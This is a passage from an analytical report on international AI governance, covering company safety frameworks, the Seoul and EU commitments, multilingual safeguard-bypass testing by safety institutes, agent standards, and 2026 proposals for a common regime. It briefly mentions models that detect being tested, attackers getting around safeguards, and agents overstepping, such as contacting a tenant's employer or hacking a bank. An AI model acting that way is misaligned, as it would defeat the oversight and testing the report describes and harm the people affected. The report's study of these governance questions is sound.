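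Even when a developer words a threshold carefully, tests do not always show clearly whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### When rivals set the baseline

All three companies take their competitors into account. Google may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, since releasing its own would then add less risk. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

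Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some commitments still apply whatever competitors do, including one to keep at least the current protections against chemical and biological misuse.

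Anthropic's argument is reasonable for one company but works poorly if every developer adopts it, because each would measure its risk against the others' models and none would have to answer for the risk they create together. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to state the total risk as well as its own contribution. Its board and a separate trust must approve any risk report in which the comparison with rivals is a major factor in the decision to proceed. Anthropic also commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

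Outside checks on such decisions are still limited. Anthropic requires an external review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version omits important information. Its trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic calls external review "an experiment" because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

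### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included American, European, Korean, Emirati and Chinese developers, a wider range than in most AI agreements.

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to assess the risks of its most capable models throughout their life and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. It would explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep them there. The companies also promised to report publicly on their progress and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in their assessments.

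Publication is the easiest part to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in an edition that predates Anthropic's 2026 revision. All twelve came from the 20 Seoul signatories, so 60 per cent of them had kept their promise to publish one. The other eight included Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.

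Compliance with the promise not to proceed is harder to judge, because the companies set the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's current policy fits the promise poorly, since the company no longer commits unconditionally to meeting its own recommendations for the most dangerous capabilities, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its policy does not require it. The commitments include no procedure for deciding whether that satisfies the promise, and a company that breaks them faces only criticism.

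### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act turned parts of these promises into law. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some of that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants contributed.

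The code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework does not track manipulation, so signing the code commits the company to more than its framework does. The signatory also defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and justifies accepting the remaining risk. It reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, normally before putting the model on the European market.

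The code asks for independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. It also sets deadlines for initial incident reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. This lets a public authority see evidence that developers otherwise keep to themselves. But each developer still chooses its own thresholds, so the AI Office could receive reports on the same danger that use different ones.

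Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, because the Act grants one only for following harmonised standards.

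According to European Parliament Research, the Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard. That is a fair description of how the code is used in practice, but the legal difference between the two will probably last for years. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. If it requested one in December and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, developers would have a standard to follow in about May 2030.

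### Testing one model in several countries

Governments would find it easier to agree on limits if their testers could agree on results. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the network, which does not include China, changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

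The network's first joint exercise was a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. These subjects were reasonable for a pilot, but none is a dangerous capability.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safety more directly. Teams put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model both marked the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI marker's reliability compared with the human reviewers also varied. The teams concluded that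 they needed clearer instructions for the human reviewers and translations that fit the local culture.

In the third exercise, in July 2025, the network tested agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. The United States had helped lead the pilot but was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

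These exercises do not show how often two competent teams would disagree about the same model. In the second one, different teams worked in different languages, so a gap between two results could come from the model, the translation or the marking. To measure disagreement, several institutes would have to test one model for the same dangerous capability, with the same access and budget, and report separately whether it had crossed a stated threshold. None of the three exercises did this. A regulator asked to accept a foreign institute's finding that a model is safe therefore has little evidence of how much another team's result would have differed.

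### What experts agree on

Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of panel nominations includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: they may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but people may be harmed while they wait for conclusive evidence. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls global risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

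The Singapore Consensus, an agenda for safety research updated in July 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The contributors agree on the need for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, secure access for independent evaluators, and studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker. They also list "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" among the research priorities for biological and chemical weapons. Company frameworks already contain thresholds for these weapons, but the contributors evidently do not consider the problem solved.

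The 2026 edition also gives more weight to preparing society for failures, for example by patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The contributors found that attackers can consistently get around the safeguards on models with advanced biological and chemical abilities. But they concluded that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and they called for stronger incentives and accountability.

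Researchers do not yet know how much safety frameworks reduce risk. They could compare emissions from certified and uncertified factories, but a framework aimed at rare catastrophes could look successful for years simply because no catastrophe occurred. Researchers can test parts of a framework, such as how long a safeguard withstands skilled attackers. Those results would be more informative than the number of companies with a framework, which shows only that the documents exist.

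### Standards for agents

Agents need some rules of their own because they act on other systems and affect people who never chose to use them. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under "least privilege", an agent receives only the access it needs, and under "traceable identity", others can establish which agent acted and for whom. In the earlier late-rent example, least privilege could stop the agent from contacting the tenant's employer, and traceable identity would let the employer find out who was responsible for the message. The report also covers audit records, the ability to interrupt an agent, and the behaviour of several agents together, for which methods are among the least developed.

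Several organisations are trying to turn such ideas into standards. Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for agents, mapped 18 AI security initiatives in August 2026. Seven were working on agents, with no visible coordination between most of them. They included NIST's Agent Standards Initiative, the Cloud Security Alliance, the benchmarking group MLCommons, and TC260, the Chinese committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework. Only two or three of the 18 covered catastrophic risk, and about the same number covered certification.

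Duplication does some good while nobody knows which approach works best, but incompatible designs could become established before anyone reconciles them. If two groups adopt different ways for an agent to prove its identity, a bank that supports one may have to turn away agents that use the other. Zenity sees a real chance of convergence among the six groups other than TC260, partly because several share corporate backers. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives, and Anthropic takes part in eight. Chinese companies and research institutes write TC260's standards through a state-run process, and Zenity found no channel connecting that work to other governments' efforts.

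Zenity recommends a small industry body to track who is doing what, because NIST's usual process takes years and is already struggling to keep up with agents. Some groups working on AI security have begun a similar effort called MOSAIC. According to SANS, they plan to share their scopes and timetables on a common platform without adding new committees, and to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean.

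## Why there is no single regime: the explanations tested

In July 2026 the United Nations scientific panel on AI reported that over 40 types of governance instrument exist across companies, countries and international bodies. The panel found them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely measured for real-world effect. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs.

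The figure counts types rather than documents, and a single type, such as technical standards or voluntary commitments by developers, can include dozens of texts. *Governing AI for Humanity*, by an earlier UN advisory body, referred to hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, none of them both truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage.

The panel favours a wide mix of binding and voluntary instruments, and having many is not a fault in itself. Civil aviation also has national laws, technical standards and company manuals, but they all rest on one treaty. Explanations for why AI has no equivalent treaty mostly concern speed, measurement, rivalry, values, interests or institutions.

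### Speed

Many people blame the lack of a single regime on the pace of AI. A standard takes years to write, and by the time it is finished, the systems have changed so much that it no longer fits them. Governments and companies therefore write their own rules.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports interviews with 50 experts on AI standards and puts the time needed for an ISO standard at 18, 24 or 36 months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the time horizon of AI models was doubling every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Most of the tasks involve software.

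- 18 months ÷ 3.6 months = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32
- 36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10 doublings, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

Suppose a committee starts writing a standard when models can do one-hour tasks. If the trend holds and the standard takes 18 months, models will be able to do 32-hour tasks by the time it appears. If it takes 36 months, they will be able to do 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work.

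The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The UN panel cites a range of four to seven months, and at seven months the rise is only about 6-fold to 35-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, though the horizons were less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those at Google. The gap is also growing, so abilities in real work may be rising more slowly than the trend. Even a sixfold rise would be a problem for a standard that lists test tasks.

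But a standard goes out of date this way only if its content depends on what models can do. Whether a model's horizon is one hour or 1,000 hours, a company can test it before release, record the results and let an outsider read them. Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that ISO and similar bodies write process standards on settled subjects and leave detailed test methods to faster groups, such as MLCommons and the government institutes that test AI models.

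The EU's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI Act is also evidence against the speed of AI development as the main explanation, because the EU objected to the standard's aims rather than its age. Speed does help explain why there are no shared limits on dangerous capabilities. A process standard leaves each company to set those limits itself.

### Measurement

Nobody can standardise a test that does not yet work, and without a reliable test, two countries cannot agree on a limit or rely on each other's findings.

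The UN panel considers evaluation methods critically underdeveloped. It also argues that testers should examine the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, surroundings and users. This makes a common test harder to write, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Many documents also require human oversight, but there is no accepted way to measure it.

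Measurement problems are not the whole explanation, however, because governments also disagree about things they can already measure. They can estimate how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but the EU's threshold for extra duties is a tenth of California's and South Korea's.

The reply is that computing power is only a stand-in for danger, and that the thresholds would probably move closer together if researchers could show at what point a model becomes dangerous. That is plausible, but even with better tests, governments would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

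### Rivalry

Another explanation is the rivalry between the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models. A global regime needs both governments, but each sees AI as a source of military and economic strength and fears that limits or inspections would help the other. Each therefore gathers its own group of countries instead.

The American group is Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals. According to the think tank ITIF (2026), the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. A separate AI Opportunity Statement has 35 signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation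 of AI.

*Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the State Department had drafted a letter telling signatories of the statement that they could not also join China's rival framework. The letter does not name China, but it reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan, which has minerals needed for advanced chips, had joined both groups.

The American group has kept developing. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

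Rivalry makes a worldwide agreement harder, but it isn't the main obstacle, because countries on the same side don't have common rules either. The EU joined Pax Silica in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), yet its AI rules still differ widely from those of the United States and Japan, which are also members. Pax Silica does little to bring these rules together because it is mainly about supplies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that experts at a July meeting questioned what the group had to offer without a public roadmap. The experts were told that many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after the US government suspended Fable.

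### Values and aims

Governments may also want different things from AI rules. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and infrastructure) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

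The difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The reply from OECD (2026) shows that the form asked respondents to choose up to four themes, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. Respondents were also self-selected. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. According to the summary on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the meeting's co-chairs saw four areas of emerging convergence, including the need to build capacity rather than just provide access.

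A ministry that lacks engineers may also want capacity to check whether systems are safe. The two aims conflict mainly because both require money and attention. A government with few AI experts may see little reason to spend their time negotiating limits on models that only a few foreign companies can build.

Values divide countries more sharply when a standard has to contain a number. An American rule of thumb treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If the CV-screening tool passes 10 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.8 and the tool meets the rule. But one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy under British equality laws. Both countries oppose discrimination and can calculate the ratio, but a common pass mark would still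 require one of them to change its law or accept a standard that conflicts with it.

This explanation works well for bias and for political content, where Chinese rules differ most from Western ones, but poorly for biological weapons, because almost no government wants chatbots to help members of the public make them.

### Interests

Whoever writes a rule can base it on what they already do, so that their rivals have to pay to change. There are several texts because companies and governments each promote their own for this reason.

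Roberts and Ziosi found some support for this. Interviewees described large technology companies placing experts in several national committees at once, which lets one company influence several of the votes in ISO. One interviewee contrasted people paid to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. But OpenAI and some other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. They preferred newer groups, which work faster and more closely with the companies.

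Corporate influence explains why the rules are weak better than it explains why they are separate. A company that can dominate a committee should want one worldwide standard, because it would then have to win only once and could sell the same product everywhere.

The lack of pressure to agree may matter more. Unlike telephone networks, AI products do not need common safety standards to work. In some industries, a few large buyers can force a standard on their suppliers. But customers for general-purpose AI are spread across every sector, and Roberts and Ziosi doubt that any of them has that much influence over developers.

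### Institutions

Many bodies with overlapping mandates take part in AI governance, and none has authority over the others. The UN panel calls the existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Companies and governments can take a proposal to whichever venue suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. The UN advisory body also found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven prominent non-UN initiatives it examined, while seven countries had joined all of them.

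This describes the problem accurately but explains less than it seems to, because international bodies have only the authority that states give them. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN's dialogue on AI lacks the legal power to turn discussion into enforceable commitments, but its members could have designed it differently. They also describe the United States as absent from the July meeting, although Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser spoke there. Sending an adviser takes little commitment and doesn't show whether a government would accept binding decisions from the same body.

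Once organisations' work overlaps, a single regime becomes harder to create. Each organisation has staff and members who would lose influence in a merger. A government that dislikes one organisation's draft can also wait for a better one from another.

### How three other fields got common rules

Civil aviation, banking and nuclear power all faced some of these obstacles, and each still acquired common international rules.

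**Aviation.** In 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Countries needed an agreement because airlines can't fly to another country without its permission, and because pilots and controllers from different countries have to understand each other. Under the convention, states accept each other's aircraft and crew certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state may depart from a standard, but it has to notify ICAO.

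ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground an aircraft; other states impose the penalties. In May 2021, for example, American regulators found that Mexico's supervision fell short of ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023.

**Banking.** Central banks from ten large economies set up the Basel Committee after a German bank, Herstatt, collapsed in 1974 and left foreign banks unpaid. In the 1980s American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, the money that absorbs losses, without losing business to foreign rivals that held less. They reached a deal with Britain in 1987, which put pressure on Japan and the others to join. The 1988 Basel Accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed 8 million dollars of capital for a 100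 million dollar loan to a company, but only 4 million for 100 million dollars of home mortgages, which counted at half their value.

The Committee's decisions have no legal force. Its members write them into national law and review each other's rules. In 2014 reviewers found the EU "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no fine. Even so, governments well outside the original group also adopted the rules, because a bank from a badly supervised country may have trouble opening branches in financial centres.

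**Nuclear safeguards.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on drafting the treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Other countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

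These countries declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check it with seals, cameras and samples. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The system missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and it didn't stop North Korea from leaving the treaty and then testing a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

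| Obstacle or incentive | Aviation | Banking | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rule-making | About two years for a typical standard | 14 years from the Committee's founding to the first accord | 25 years from the first bomb to the treaty |
| Difficult measurement | Seldom | Often | Mainly for hidden activity |
| Rival blocs | Yes; the Soviet Union joined only in 1970 | Little among the founders | Yes |
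| Conflicting aims | Over routes and fares | Over how much capital to require | Over disarmament and access to technology |
| Cost of staying outside | Lost routes | Harder access to foreign markets | Less access to fuel and technology |

Slow rule-making did not prevent an international regime in any of these fields, although aircraft and reactors change much less in two years than AI models do. Rivalry did not prevent the nuclear treaty, and the aviation regime worked for 26 years without the Soviet Union. An imperfect measure can also be enough, since the common banking rules survived large differences in how banks measured risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their answers implied capital ratios up to two percentage points above or below a 10 per cent benchmark, a difference equal to a quarter of the original minimum.

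AI differs most from the other fields in the last row. A developer or country that ignores international AI standards does not lose access to airspace, markets or fuel, so the obstacles that other fields overcame are enough to prevent agreement. The incentive explanation is therefore the strongest, followed by the measurement explanation, since a government can hardly exclude a model for failing a test that nobody trusts.

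The missing penalty may not be permanent. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a few countries control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that control over computing power could support an agency modelled on the IAEA. The comparison with nuclear material is weaker after training, because a thief can copy a model, unlike plutonium, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Pax Silica already offers its members investment and closer cooperation on supplies. So far it asks them to choose a side and coordinate export controls, but it doesn't make access conditional on meeting a safety standard.

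### Whether a single regime would be better

These explanations all assume that a single regime is worth having. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined that assumption in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of other international bodies.

They argued for centralisation on the grounds that one organisation can have more political power than many small ones and wastes less effort. It also makes participation cheaper. In the summer of 2026, a ministry that wanted to follow AI diplomacy had to cover a G7 summit in Évian, a Pax Silica summit in Washington, several overlapping UN meetings in Geneva and a conference in Shanghai within about six weeks. Togo would struggle to staff all of these meetings, though the United States can.

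They warned that a central body may be slow and brittle. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because each stricter rule gives some country a reason to stay out. A company may use forum shopping to find the weakest rules, but a group of small states may use it to get around a body that large states have blocked. The three concluded that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

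Political scientists call overlapping institutions without a hierarchy a "regime complex", a term Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced in a 2004 study of plant genetic resources. Robert Keohane and Victor later argued that such an arrangement can suit climate policy better than one comprehensive treaty, because it can use different rules for different problems and adapt as knowledge improves. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, however, argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit from fragmentation because they can choose among institutions and leave one that stops serving them, while weaker states find it harder to form alliances. The American draft letter fits their account, since it would let Washington decide which other group its partners may join.

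Supporters of plural rules also point out that a shared rule can spread a mistake to every country that adopts it. The Basel Accord required no capital against loans to the governments of OECD countries. European rules kept this treatment for Greek bonds, and many banks had set aside nothing for losses on them when Greece defaulted in 2012. If countries had used different rules, some banks would probably have been better prepared. AI researchers understand their subject less well than bankers understood government debt, so a worldwide limit set today could easily be wrong.

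The argument from learning depends on somebody comparing the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* accepts that developers' different methods have encouraged experimentation but finds that they also make it hard to compare safeguards or see the overall risk. The UN panel found that AI instruments rarely measure their effects. Countries are therefore running many experiments at once and recording few of the results. Common definitions and reporting would fix part of this problem without requiring common limits. New York and California, for example, have coordinated how they define AI incidents while keeping separate laws.

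The value of uniform rules also depends on the kind of harm. If Britain and the United States regulate hiring tools differently, each country's mistakes mostly harm its own people, and each can copy whatever works better in the other. A model that helps someone start a pandemic would harm countries that had no say in its release, and nobody could learn from the failure in time. The case for a single regime is much stronger for harms like this, as is the case for keeping it narrow enough that the United States and China might both join.

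## Proposals for a common regime, from the UN to the G7 and China

Between June and November 2026, governments and AI companies launched or signed at least five plans for common rules on advanced AI. They added to a UN process and a Council of Europe treaty, both from 2024. The plans differ most in who belongs to them and in what a country or developer would lose by staying outside. The groups with the widest membership have almost no power over their members, and the plans under which outsiders would lose a lot mostly exclude China.

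### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN's work on AI rests on the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. A year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it the first universal agreement on AI governance. The compact creates no legal duties, and on standards it only calls on standards organisations to work together on compatible texts. Its main results for AI are a scientific panel and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

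The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety, and the first full report is due in 2027, according to United Nations (2026). Tanner and colleagues explain that the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. That fear is reasonable, since a government that dislikes a recommendation has a motive to attack the science behind it. But no other part of the UN process is responsible for turning the evidence into requirements, so the panel can find that safety tests are unreliable, and governments can discuss the finding, without anyone drafting a better test.

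Some researchers doubt that the panel has shown its independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's report lists its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. The report contains no declarations of members' interests. Member states appoint the members from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and the secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policies to promote. It is also unclear whether governments can change the panel's text, as they can when they approve the main summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report line by line.

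The critics want published declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clear account of how the panel's members settle disagreements. Most of these measures would be cheap, and the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The critics do not claim that anyone has captured the panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

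They also object that the panel relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Declarations of interest would not solve this harder problem, because much of the evidence about frontier models exists only inside the companies.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN members, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries among more than 3,000 participants. In an opening speech published on the UN website, Guterres argued that safety "travels with the technology" once countries agree on tests, ways to measure risk and who is responsible. The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs. A second session will take place in New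 York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

Because so many countries take part, the Dialogue is a good place to agree on terms. For example, it could define "serious AI incident" so that Kenya and Canada report the same kinds of events. But it has no mechanism for meeting the other four conditions of a unified regime.

### The Secretary-General's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, Guterres called on governments to begin work on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted them to develop it within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight.

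allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that at the Security Council the next day, Guterres also asked for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. A baseline could become a shared minimum requirement, which none of the UN's earlier AI texts contains.

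Three days before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the plan more modestly. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but a framework that countries can use to build their own safety infrastructure. If so, governments would be free to ignore the baselines, and the overseers would have no right to enter a laboratory. They could evaluate only the models that developers chose to give them, which is roughly the position of Britain's AI Security Institute today.

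The deadline is also tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it. The Dialogue will convene only once before the deadline. ISO's default voting and comment periods alone take 38 weeks. A year might be enough to agree on a list of terms and a common form for reporting incidents, but probably not on test methods that specialists still dispute.

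At the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale.

Guterres's framework would only partly help her. Better testing might make such an attack less likely, and shared incident reports could warn other countries about it. But nothing in the outline would make a company in California compensate a bank in Bridgetown. Barbados could require a kill switch by law, though a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power over a large developer. The switch would also cut off only users in Barbados, and the agent attacking the bank might be working for someone abroad.

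Many governments could not respond well even with a framework in place. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. In its Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the summit therefore asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors.

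### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The idea of a new international institution has more support among governments than it had a year ago. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China was among them. By 20 November, 32 states had signed.

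The signatories call on companies to develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

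OpenAI's release of Astra shows how the last of these powers could be useful. In the 27 days between the company's first warning and the release, such an institution could have brought governments together and let their testers examine the safeguards. It would first have needed its own threshold, and either OpenAI's cooperation or a law requiring that cooperation.

Such an institution could meet the conditions for shared requirements and shared checks. The text contains nothing on penalties and only a modest promise to "explore" an institution. But it names verification as a task for an international body more clearly than the other political declarations of 2026 do.

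### A treaty with wide exceptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the only treaty among these efforts. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. The United States, Israel, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025.

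A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must take measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, and consider whether to ban some uses. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have a way to complain and enough information to do so. Each party sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of all the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose fines.

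These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the duties directly and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

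The treaty would therefore cover a ministry that used the CV-screening tool from the earlier examples, but a supermarket using the same tool might face quite different rules in two countries that had both ratified the treaty. A frontier model still in development would usually not be covered, although some of the most serious risks arise before release.

A treaty's rules bind only the states that have ratified it, and only once it is in force. By mid-2025 the convention had more than a dozen signatories but no ratifications. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Tucker and colleagues nevertheless list it among instruments "already in operation".

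The convention does well on shared terms because it uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. But its requirements are general and contain no limits, and parties do not have to accept each other's findings about a system.

### Three proposals over lunch at Évian

Heads of AI companies proposed a different approach at the G7 summit in Évian, where they joined the leaders for a working lunch on 17 June 2026. Axios' *New global order* quotes two of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that worked closely with other democracies.

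Dario Amodei of Anthropic focused more on who should have access to the technology. The Next Web, relying on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that he proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, with China excluded. He also wanted countries to cooperate against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. The lunch ended without binding commitments.

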